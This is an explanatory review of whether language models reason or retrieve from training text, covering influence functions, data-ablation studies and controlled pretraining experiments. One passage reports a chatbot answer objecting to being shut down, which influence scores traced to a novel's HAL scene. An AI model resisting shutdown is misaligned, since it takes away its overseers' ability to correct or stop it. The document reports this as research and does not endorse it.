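# Whether language models learn to reason from their training text

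## What the dispute is about

Large language models are computer programs that produce text one piece at a time. The best of them now solve problems that take many steps, from school algebra to research mathematics. Researchers disagree about where that ability comes from. Some think a model combines human-written methods, worked examples and plans from its training text. Others think a model can work out an answer from basic principles, much as a person might.

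### How a model learns

A language model starts as a network of numbers, called weights, which developers set at random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text from a very large collection of documents and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After many repetitions, the weights hold much of what the documents contain, though not as text that anyone can look up.

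Post-training shapes how the pretrained model behaves. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that earn a reward. Mathematics and programming suit RL well because a computer can score the attempts by checking whether an answer is correct or whether code runs.

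A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* dates the practice to 2022, when researchers found that models did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt contained examples of written-out reasoning, or just asked for step-by-step thinking. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to write such steps unprompted. Each token that the model writes goes back into its context window, the text it can take into account, and so affects the tokens that follow. The weights stay fixed throughout, and the growing text serves as scratch paper. (Whether the written steps describe how the model really reached its answer is a separate matter, and several researchers doubt it.)

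### Three accounts of a correct answer

A language model is asked for the slope of the line through the points (2, 5) and (6, 17), and it correctly answers 3. The dispute is about how it reached that answer.

The model may have retrieved the answer. In that case, the training text contained this exercise or a near copy, and the weights stored the result or the worked solution. If someone changes the second point to (6, 19), a model that can only retrieve has no stored answer for the new exercise and may well write 3 again.

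The model may have recombined things it learned separately. Its training text held thousands of other slope exercises, the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) in textbooks and computer code, and a lot of arithmetic. These gave the model procedural knowledge, meaning knowledge of how to do something that applies to many cases. It puts the new numbers into the formula, subtracts to get 12 and 4, and divides. It can do this even though this pair of points never appeared in its training text.

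The model may instead have derived the answer from first principles, without having seen the slope formula. A straight line rises by the same amount, m, for every unit step to the right. From x = 2 to x = 6 there are four steps, and the line rises by 12, so 4m = 12 and m = 3. Repeating the argument with letters in place of the numbers gives the general formula.

The derivation also uses things that somebody had to learn, such as what a straight line is and how a letter can stand for an unknown number. The three accounts therefore lie on a scale based on the size of the pieces the model brings to the problem, from whole answers to methods to definitions and rules of inference. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls a precise version of the last of these, David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements. Each statement is either an axiom of logic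 or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". By that definition, even the purest derivation recombines pieces, though very small ones. A single answer can also combine pieces of different sizes, since a model might recall that 17 − 5 is 12 while it applies the slope formula as a method.

The accounts still lead to different expectations, which is what makes the dispute testable.

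| Test | Retrieval | Recombination | Derivation from first principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare problems | Accuracy follows how often the problem, or a near copy, occurs in the text | Accuracy follows how often the method occurs | Rarity matters little; the length of the argument matters more |
| Renamed problems (same logic, unfamiliar words) | Accuracy collapses | Accuracy drops if the model finds its method through the usual words | Accuracy holds |
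| Removed training text | Removing the answers removes the ability | The ability survives until the methods go too | The model rebuilds the missing method from what is left |
| New discoveries | None, except by luck | New results from known concepts and techniques | New concepts and techniques as well |

These are expectations for pure cases, and real results are harder to interpret. A model may have learned a sound method but fail to use it because the problem is worded unusually. Failure on a renamed problem shows that the model depends on wording, which is consistent with both retrieval and imperfect recombination. Removing text from the training data separates recombination from derivation more cleanly, but it is expensive because it requires training a new model.

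### Retrieval that is only approximate

Subbarao Kambhampati, a researcher on automated planning, has the best-developed sceptical position. His *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) describes what models do as "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns its records exactly, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, so it blends what it has read and is not guaranteed to reproduce even a text it has memorised. Kambhampati attributes both the apparent creativity of models and their fabrications to this blending.

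Planning problems often require a hard search through possibilities, and Kambhampati saw nothing in next-word prediction that would supply one. His group also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which solved about 30% of a set of planning problems about stacking blocks. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, GPT-4's performance fell sharply, though ordinary planning software has no trouble with such changes. Kambhampati compares the difficulty of interpreting a model's correct answers to that of judging job candidates by asking why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear the question had to think, but a good answer now mostly shows that someone has studied lists of interview questions, and a language model can train on all of those lists.

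Kambhampati also splits planning into having the relevant knowledge (what each action requires and causes, standard recipes, and past cases) and assembling it into a plan whose steps do not interfere with each other. He said models had the knowledge but could not assemble it. In the terms used above, he denied that they could do either recombination or derivation. This is a strong claim, and it rested on models from 2023.

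His more recent statements are milder. He told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that approximate retrieval lies "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. On this view, a chain of thought works like mumbling to oneself to jog the memory, with the words changing the context until a useful continuation becomes likely. He also describes models as "stitching together" a plausible result for a checker to verify. He accepts the models' achievements, including OpenAI's solution in May 2026 of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. But a thesis that allows for stitching is close to recombination, and it is no longer obvious what a model would have to do to refute it.

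### Models that reason as people do

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. Quanta Magazine asked him whether the unit distance proof had relied on outside help such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. He replied that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and that humans do not use Lean when they reason. He also dismisses a 2025 paper in which Apple researchers reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on fairly simple puzzles. He says they had found a quirk of training that models since GPT-5.5 no longer have.

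The proof is good evidence that the model can reach a new result, but weaker evidence of how it does so. OpenAI published a summary of the chain of thought, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model, and a tidy summary will look like human reasoning however the model reached the result. Psychology offers some support of a different kind. According to Antikythera's *Generality*, chatbots that answer without a chain of thought tend to take the same mental shortcuts as people who answer quickly and effortlessly. This is suggestive, but a model could also have picked up the shortcuts from the human writing it learned to predict.

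One can reject Bubeck's comparison and still object to calling models "mere pattern matchers" or "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021. People who use these labels often conclude that a model has only stored text because it was trained to predict text. That does not follow. If the training text contains a worked subtraction with numbers that nobody has printed before, the model cannot find the next token in a stored string, but it can compute it with a procedure for subtraction. Training a model to predict text can therefore lead it to learn procedures. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model has learned one, and people who call it a "mere" pattern matcher assume in advance that it has not.

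Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, used the phrase "stochastic parrots" as a joke on the day that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had obtained the proof with models from the company Anthropic. Not all sceptics changed their minds. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but noted that it had depended on months of guidance from Alpöge, the Lean proof checker, and a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Lean. He had not heard of any new technique or concept in the proof. His main complaint was that the approach lacks generality, since medicine and business have nothing like Lean.

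### Models in a sealed box

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, claims in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that language models owe their abilities almost entirely to imitation. In his account, pretraining teaches them to predict what a person would write, and then they write it. He contrasts this with humanity, which invented language, science and industry without training data from outside. In the discussion under the essay, he imagines millions of language models sealed in a datacenter with a virtual world to live in and no new human data for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks it is impossible that language models as we know them would make scientific and technological progress like ours under those conditions.

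Byrnes gives his reasons in an earlier essay, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, which divides progress into generating ideas, selecting the good ones and accumulating them. He writes that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in. Models generate plenty of ideas, and in mathematics the proof checker Lean can select the good ones. But people developed mathematics long before proof checkers existed, because they could judge whether an idea made sense, and they use the same judgement in fields where no checker is possible. Byrnes expects that models isolated in the same way, updating their weights on whatever seemed right to them, would learn their own mistakes and then build on them.

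The unit distance proof is evidence against part of this. If Bubeck is right that the model worked without Lean, it must have had some ability of its own to distinguish promising approaches from dead ends, at least within a single problem.

Accumulating knowledge is the harder obstacle. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that a model that has had one conversation on a topic normally remembers nothing of it in the next. Byrnes doubts that keeping notes would solve this. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, another of his 2026 essays, he imagines a model trained on text from which someone has removed linear algebra and everything that grew out of it. He predicts that, even with linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the model would fail at hard questions that go beyond them. Concepts in linear algebra build on one another,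 so nobody can understand eigenvectors before matrix multiplication. A student's brain would change over weeks of studying the same books, but the model's weights do not change however long it writes, and it has only a fixed number of layers of computation in which to make sense of the page before it writes the next token.

A critic in that discussion replied that the chain of thought removes the limit. The model can write out what its last layers compute, its first layers can process that text at the next step, and RL could train the model to write explanations that suit it. Byrnes answered that such text is just more textbook material. The critic agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning but said larger ones might manage it. Byrnes himself says nobody has run the experiment. Others expect researchers to overcome the obstacle in some other way. Transformer's *Teaching AI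 to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks continual learning may be easier than it looks, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

The sealed box proves less than it may seem to about where a correct answer comes from. A model could derive the slope formula from scratch in one conversation, lose it when the conversation ends, and fail in the box for that reason alone. Byrnes himself says that his claim concerns open-ended learning over long periods, and that how deeply a model imitates people within one answer is a different matter. He also rejects the "stochastic parrots" label and credits models with deep knowledge.

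### Does recombination fall short of reasoning?

Learning its methods from text does not mean a model cannot reason. Almost everyone who can find a slope learned the formula from a teacher, and nobody concludes that they cannot reason. Where a method came from is separate from whether it is used soundly, and for many purposes the use is what matters. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that one wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not".

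This reply does not make models and people equal, because somebody had to invent the slope formula. Byrnes agrees that individual humans hardly ever go more than a small step beyond what they were taught, but answers that humans collectively have gone enormously further. In Byrnes's summary, the AI researcher Quintin Pope attributes much of this progress to communication, since humans pass on ideas at a far higher rate than other animals do, and argues that language models resemble humans in this respect. Byrnes objects that Pope leaves out selection and accumulation. A model in one conversation does not look so different from a well-educated person at a desk. A civilisation should be compared with a long succession of models, each learning from the work of the last, and there is little evidence about that case.

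The other argument is that "it only recombines" rules out very little, because there are so many possible combinations. A model that knows only 1,000 procedures and can chain ten of them in any order has 10³⁰ possible chains, almost all of them untried. If the pieces are as small as Hilbert's, "it only recombines" rules out no provable theorem. The 17.4 million lines of Lean in Alpöge's proof are a long chain of steps, each of which a computer can check.

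A result may both contain a new idea and extend existing ones. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that a Claude model had made an advance on the distribution of prime numbers. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide (*No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*). Anthropic presented the same result as AI extending the reach of mathematicians' existing ideas.

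The argument from numbers shows that the combinations exist, but not that a model can find them. Having 10³⁰ combinations makes the limit weak, but it also makes the search hopeless without guidance, which was Kambhampati's original point about planning. In practice, a recombining model is limited by how well it picks the next piece, how reliably bad attempts are discarded (by its own judgement, a checker or a person such as Alpöge), and which pieces are missing. A model can in principle build the missing pieces in mathematics, but in chemistry or biology some of them are measurements, and combining known steps cannot replace the experiment needed to obtain an unpublished one.

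### Why the answer bears on misuse

The dispute has practical consequences when the procedure in question is for making a weapon rather than calculating a slope. If models retrieve procedures from their training text, deleting the finished instructions from that text removes the ability. If they recombine methods they have learned, the ability can survive in the component methods. Many of these also appear in ordinary textbooks and laboratory manuals, so the developer has to decide how much legitimate knowledge to give up. If models derive procedures themselves, data filtering, the removal of chosen material before training, does little, and the developer needs other protections, such as control over who may use the model. To the extent that ability comes from text, the choice of text is a safety decision, even for a developer who collects everything available without considering what to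 leave out.

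## Tracing a model's reasoning to its training documents

The most direct way to find out whether an answer depends on a document is to retrain the model without that document and ask the question again. Nobody can afford to do this for many documents. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the computing cost of its 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million. Retraining that model five million times, leaving out a different document each time, would cost about $14 trillion.

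Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how much each training document raised or lowered the probability of a given output. This estimate is the document's influence score. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang introduced it to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) showed how to apply it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

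### From retraining to a formula

Training searches for the weights that give the lowest average loss. The loss L(z, θ) is high when a model with weights θ assigns a low probability to the text of document z. Over N documents the average is

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

Let θ* be the weights that minimise J. Now suppose that one document z counts for slightly more, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of z, and setting it to −1/N amounts to removing z. The best weights now depend on ε, and at the minimum every slope is zero:

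∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Here ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight. Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. Training on the document moves the weights toward values that make its text more likely. The weights move very little in directions where the loss curves sharply, because even a small change there would raise the loss on the rest of the training text.

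What matters is the effect on an output, so let f be the log-probability of the model's answer. By the chain rule,

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

A document scores high if learning it moves the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely.

A model with a single weight shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the "documents" are the numbers 2, 4 and 6, and the loss is half the squared distance between the weight and the number. The best weight is the mean, 4, and H is 1. The formula predicts that adding a second copy of 6 will shift the best weight by (6 − 4)/3, or about 0.67. The true shift is 0.5, because the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 6 is 4.5. The formula is a linear approximation, so in this example it becomes more accurate as the number of documents grows.

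For a language model, H is too large to store or invert. With 7 billion weights, it has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or EK-FAC. It treats the layers of the network as independent, which leaves one block of H per layer. It then assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs, so two much smaller matrices can replace each block. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries and the two small matrices have 17 million each. Inverting the small matrices is easy and gives the inverse of the whole block. The eigenvalue correction uses sampled gradients to re-estimate how sharply the loss curves along each of the block's main directions. EK-FAC covers only the feed-forward layers and leaves out attention, the part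 of the network that carries information from one token to another.

A deeper problem is that the derivation assumes training reached a single best set of weights, whereas language models stop well short of one. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions have poorly predicted the results of actually retraining neural networks. They interpret the scores more narrowly, as estimates of how the finished model would change if it trained a little more on the document while staying close to its present weights and outputs. They expect this to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. This is a serious gap here because learning a general method of subtraction may well be such a reorganisation.

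In their first results, influence was spread over many training passages, which suggests that typical outputs do not come from memorising a handful of them. Larger models were also influenced by text that was more abstractly related to their outputs. For an answer in which a chatbot objected to being shut down, the most influential passages for an 810-million-parameter model only shared words with the answer, such as "continue". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, is reluctant to part from the crew.

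### Forty facts and forty calculations

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied the method to simple mathematics in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They reasoned that if a model retrieves its solutions, each solution should depend heavily on a few specific documents, but if it has learned a procedure, the same broad set of documents should have a small and similar effect on its solutions to every problem of that kind.

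The researchers studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same text. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions. For the smaller model, the reasoning questions were 20 two-step calculations, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and 20 slope problems of the kind discussed above. The larger model was given the same slope problems and 20 linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91. They chose types of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time. The scores covered the whole written solution, including the chain of thought.

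Scoring all of the pretraining text would have taken about as much compute as pretraining. The researchers instead sampled 5 million 512-token documents, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, across all stages of the run.

To compare outputs, they divided each score by the output's information content, which is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. An output of 20 nats has a probability of about two in a billion. A document with a score of 0.5 raises the output's log-probability from −20 to −19.5, making it about 1.65 times as likely. The normalised score is 0.5/20 = 0.025 per nat. For a short answer of 5 nats, the same score would be 0.1 per nat.

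The formula concerns probabilities, so the researchers also checked whether it predicts accuracy. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading questions, some of which require counting or subtraction, then removed 2,000 examples and fine-tuned again. Accuracy averaged 57% after random removal and 38% after removal of the highest-scoring examples. The high-scoring examples therefore contributed more to accuracy than random ones, but the test covered only a short round of fine-tuning because repeating it on pretraining was too expensive.

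### The same documents for different numbers

Correlating the 5 million scores for one question with those for another shows how similarly the documents influence the two answers. In the smaller model, pairs of slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32 even though their numbers differed, so a document that made one solution more likely tended to do the same for the other. The average for pairs of factual questions was only 0.06.

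Slope questions also look alike, which could explain the agreement. To test this, the researchers wrote control questions with similar wording that need no reasoning. One states that the slope of a line is −22 and then asks for the slope. Its scores had an average correlation of just 0.05 with those of the real slope questions.

Each set of 20 questions makes 190 pairs. In the larger model, 138 of the slope pairs agreed more closely than any slope question did with a question of another kind. In the smaller model, this was true of 120 slope pairs and 84 arithmetic pairs. For linear equations the count was only 34, and Ruis and colleagues concluded that surface features explain most of the agreement among those questions. The pattern therefore holds for three of the four sets of reasoning questions.

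Layout also affects the correlations in the sets where the pattern holds. Two slope solutions that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89, while another pair with the same answer but different line breaks had a correlation of 0.55. A document can apparently help by showing how people lay out a solution as well as how they find one.

Individual documents also had less influence per nat on reasoning than on facts, and their influence varied less from question to question, especially in the larger model. The researchers took this as a sign that the model uses a more general set of documents for reasoning. This is weaker evidence than the correlations, because the control questions also had larger and more variable influence scores than the reasoning questions. The control questions contain their own answers, so they require neither a stored fact nor a method, and their high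 scores show that high influence does not reliably indicate factual retrieval.

### Answers and procedures

For each question, the researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01% of the sample, for the answer. They found it for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For reasoning questions, they found a full answer twice for the smaller model, each time spread over separate documents, and never for the larger one.

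A partial search of the sample found intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500, so missing calculations alone do not explain this contrast. One document containing 5 + 4 = 9 ranked 2,140th for a question that required that sum. For slopes and equations, however, the search found only three such results, so the models had less to retrieve and the comparison is weaker evidence.

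Even when a document contains an intermediate result, the match can be misleading. One set of worked exercises on the order of operations included 5 − 3 and ranked second in influence for (5 − 3) × 12. But it also ranked in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, most of which did not require 5 − 3, so its influence probably came from the procedure it demonstrated.

Documents that explain how to calculate a slope in code or mathematics appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that divides y2 − y1 by x2 − x1, and another was a multiple-choice question about the formula. Recombination predicts this result, but the result does not show that the models needed the formula, because both had seen it many times in training. Testing whether a model could derive the formula would require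 one that has never seen it.

Among the 50 most influential documents for reasoning, StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with much discussion of programming, appeared 50 times as often as expected by chance in the smaller model and 62 times as often in the larger. Other code was about twice as common as expected by chance over a much longer stretch of the ranking. Code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the solutions less likely, and was prominent for the control questions. Code clearly affects these outputs, but the scores alone do not establish that it teaches reasoning.

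### Could the decisive documents be missing?

Ruis and colleagues raise the main objection themselves. They scored only a sample of the training documents, and the ones that matter most for reasoning may be so rare that the sample missed them. If so, the models may be retrieving solutions from those documents, and the ranking would show only the most influential of the less important ones.

They think this is unlikely. The top documents are relevant, and the agreement within tasks is far too strong to be chance, while the control questions mostly don't show it. The sample included answers to many intermediate steps, but these did not rank high. It would also be strange for a model to learn small-number subtraction from rare documents when such sums are very common.

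That last point is convincing for rare documents, but less so for common ones. If thousands of documents contain 7 − 4 = 3, removing one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a low score even if the model has memorised the result. Low scores for individual documents could therefore mean either that the model uses a general method or that it has memorised a fact it saw many times.

The study therefore provides stronger evidence about how models plan a solution than about how they do the arithmetic within it. The researchers found that the specific numbers in a problem hardly affected the correlations, and suggested that attention, which the method leaves out, may handle them. The results are also consistent with a model that applies the formula but recalls the sums. Ruis and colleagues claim to have shown only that models can, in principle, reason by combining procedures, and they accept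 that models sometimes retrieve answers from contaminated training data.

### Checking the scores by retraining

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, removed text from the main training run to see whether the scores had predicted the effect. They used very small models, of 86 million and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch on equal parts web text and artificial arithmetic.

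The arithmetic text included single operations and pairs such as multiply-then-add, but never add-then-multiply. The test had 200 problems in the missing order, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. The 152-million-parameter model solved all 200, while models trained without arithmetic solved none.

This is only a modest case of recombination, because the training text included subtract-then-multiply. The skill was also narrow. Models that scored up to 99% on problems in familiar notation solved at most 2% of the same problems in ordinary English, and they almost always failed to add or subtract three-digit numbers after training on shorter ones.

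The researchers calculated influence with MAGIC. Unlike EK-FAC, which starts from the finished model, MAGIC works backwards through every training update to calculate exactly how a tiny change in the weight of each 512-token block of text would have changed the loss on the test problems. To check the scores, the researchers removed random sets of blocks, retrained from the same starting point, and compared the predicted effects with the actual ones. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the predicted order was exactly right and 0 means it was no better than chance.

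The method failed over a full run of 30,518 updates. A running quantity in the calculation grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per update, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the growth produced finite scores, but their agreement with retraining was 0.17 to 0.22, close to chance.

Short stretches of training gave far better results. In the larger model, over windows of 100 updates, median agreement was 0.99 in three cases and 0.86 in the fourth, which covered the point where the skill first appeared. Accuracy fell over longer windows. In one set of tests on the smaller model, agreement ranged from 0.57 to 0.94 at 100 updates and fell to −0.08 at 400.

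The researchers also tried a method that takes little compute because it compares gradients only at a single moment in training. Its scores had almost no relation to the results of retraining, although its ranking of arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful seemed plausible.

Even accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When the researchers changed the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the new ranking of the same blocks correlated with the old one at between −0.01 and 0.09. Patterns among kinds of text did repeat across runs. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common in both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks as they were among all blocks.

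### Removing a whole kind of text

Lee and colleagues tested which text the skill depended on by resuming training from the point where the 152-million-parameter model could solve 17 of the 200 problems. In each run, they deleted one kind of arithmetic text from the next batch of training material, and they did three runs for each kind.

| Deleted text | What it looks like | Problems solved afterwards, out of 200 |
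|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Both steps written out, in the layout of the test | 0 |
| Simple facts | 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Code traces | x = x * 2, with the result in a comment | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | "Multiply by 2 to get 34" | 143.7 |
| Random blocks | A mixture of everything | 148 |

Without the worked examples, the model may have scored zero because it no longer knew how to respond to the test's layout, even if it could still calculate. The worked examples were the only text in that layout, which gives the problem and then a marker after which the model must write its steps. The drop from 17 correct answers to none supports this explanation, since the model lost even the ability it already had. The failures in ordinary English also show how much these models depend on layout. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish learning to combine two operations from learning to respond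 in the test's layout.

The simple facts are more informative because the model solved 22 fewer problems without them, even though they share neither the test's layout nor its chaining of one result into the next. The losses from deleting code traces and verbal procedures were too small to distinguish from chance with three runs each. Deleting any of the four kinds also left slightly less arithmetic in the mixture than random deletion did, which would account for a small loss.

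Code mattered more when it came earlier. Two 86-million-parameter models went through an identical phase of arithmetic training, one after pretraining on code and the other after pretraining on web text. Neither had seen arithmetic before. The code-first model then solved 130 of 200 problems and the web-first model 26. Most of the difference seems to be one of speed, because in longer runs with random blocks removed the averages were 160.5 and 129.5. Deleting code traces during the arithmetic phase cost neither model more than random deletion did. A short attribution window can be accurate about its own stretch of training and still miss what earlier text contributed. (Other experiments on the choice of training text come in the next section.)

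### What this means for the Command R results

The failure over full runs does not refute the findings of Ruis and colleagues, who used a different method, EK-FAC. It does not unroll the training run, so it cannot overflow in the same way, and Lee and colleagues did not test it. Lee and colleagues' largest model was also only about 1/46 the size of the smaller Command R model.

There is reason to be cautious about the scores of individual documents. The two Command R models scored the same documents almost independently, with an average correlation of 0.02 on the questions they shared. Ruis and colleagues connect this to the tendency of larger models to draw on more abstract text. There is now a more mundane explanation, that rankings of individual passages vary between training runs regardless of model size. One of their replies, that the top documents were plainly relevant, is also weaker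 because a ranking that looked sensible failed when tested by retraining.

The conclusions about kinds of text are safer than those about individual documents, because patterns at that level repeated across runs. One such conclusion is that documents about a procedure affect many problems of the same type. It is reasonable to believe on current evidence that the Command R models learned the slope calculation as a procedure, but it would be unwise to name the particular pages they learned it from.

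### The examples used in fine-tuning

Ruis and colleagues scored only pretraining text. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning, where the training set is small enough to score in full and retraining takes little compute. In their main test, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 17,000 chains of thought written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

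Code and mathematics examples each helped with the other subject. Hard mathematics problems had high scores for both subjects, while easy programming tasks were the most useful for programming. The researchers then replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming tasks with easy ones, and trained again. Accuracy rose from 10% to 20% on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, and from 33.8% to 35.3% on a programming test.

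The doubling was an increase from three correct answers to six, on a competition with 30 problems. In a 14-billion-parameter version, the opposite replacement raised the 2025 competition score by exactly as much as the recommended one, from 13.3% to 23.3%. The advice about difficulty may be right, but these results are not enough to establish it.

Kou and colleagues also scored single sentences and tokens within the examples, which is more relevant to where reasoning comes from. In mathematics, the influential tokens were often connecting words such as "Wait", "However" and "Therefore", and in code they were headings and syntax. Passages containing a search for another approach after a correct answer also scored well. When the researchers cut these passages and retrained the model, accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 77.2% to 73.8%. None of this text supplies the answer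 to a new problem. Fine-tuning seems to teach, among other things, when to check a result and when to try something else, and a model can learn those habits from examples as it learns a formula.

### Matching text in open models

A simpler approach is to search the training text for phrases from the model's answers. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Olmo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. Its index lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

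In one demonstration, an Olmo model correctly solved a counting problem from AIME 2024. The tool found one step of the solution, calculating the 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the post-training data. The model may have copied that step, or it may just as well have calculated it, since anyone who works out the same quantity in the standard notation will write the same line. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output.

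The absence of a match is also hard to interpret, because a model that leaves no matches could still have taken its whole method from a textbook. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on code in which the names had been changed. Each new name breaks the matching text into shorter fragments, which many unrelated documents share. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. New numbers in a slope solution break up the matching text in the same way. Word-for-word search is therefore good at detecting retrieval but very poor at detecting recombination.

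Open models are valuable mainly because they allow better experiments. Cohere's training text is private, so outsiders cannot repeat the Command R study. Ettinger and colleagues released the data for every stage of Olmo 3, including the chains of thought used in post-training, and the intermediate checkpoints. Researchers can, for example, restart training from a checkpoint, leave out every document that explains how to calculate a slope, and see whether the model gets worse at calculating slopes. Olmo 3 comes in 7 and 32 billion parameter sizes, so this would test influence scores on models about as large as those Ruis and colleagues studied, at least over a short stretch of training.

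## Training models on chosen text

Influence scores only estimate the effect of a training document, but researchers can observe it by training models from scratch. They train two models that differ only in their training text, so any difference in ability beyond the usual variation between runs comes from the text. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) explain in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* why comparing existing models is a poor substitute. Code Llama, for example, is Llama 2 with further training on code. If it reasons better than Llama 2, the cause could be the code or the extra training.

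Researchers who want this control have to use smaller models. The largest model trained from scratch for the experiments below has 2.8 billion parameters, and one study used models with fewer than a million. Such models learn little from ordinary text, so many of the experiments rely on artificial tasks. The experiments can miss abilities that appear only in large models, and an artificial task may have a tidier structure than anything in real documents.

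Text can convey a procedure in three forms. General instructions state it in words ("divide the change in y by the change in x"). Worked examples apply it to particular numbers, as in (17 − 5)/(6 − 2) = 3. Executable code states it precisely enough for a computer to run. Ordinary training text mixes all three, so only controlled training can separate their effects.

### How separate documents add up to a chain

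Writing out steps gives a model no new information about the world, so it is not obvious why it should help. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) attributes the benefit to how facts are spread across documents. The Wikipedia page on France names its capital, and the page on Paris describes the city's climate, but few pages mention the climate of France's capital. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" and then describes the climate of Paris makes two familiar predictions instead of one unfamiliar one.

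The same thing can be put in numbers. Suppose weather reports mention whether it rained in the hills (A) and whether the river is high (B), while ferry notices mention the river (B) and whether the ferry is cancelled (C). No document mentions both A and C. If rain affects the ferry only through the river, then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) · P(B | A)

Suppose a river is high after 90% of rainy days, and a ferry company cancels its ferry on 80% of days when the river is high and 10% of other days. The chance of a cancellation after rain is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Prystawski and colleagues found that a model asked for this kind of probability directly, without working through the intermediate step, tends to give the overall rate of the outcome instead. If it rains on 30% of days and the river is high after 20% of dry days, the overall cancellation rate is only about 39%.

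They also proved a version of this for a simple case, in which variables form a line and the training text shows only neighbouring pairs. Their ideal model fits the text but is also pulled towards giving every value the same probability. For neighbours, its estimate lies between the true probability and an equal one. For two variables that never appear together in the text, it gives every value the same probability. An estimate chained through the neighbours keeps part of the true relationship, so it is always less biased than the direct one.

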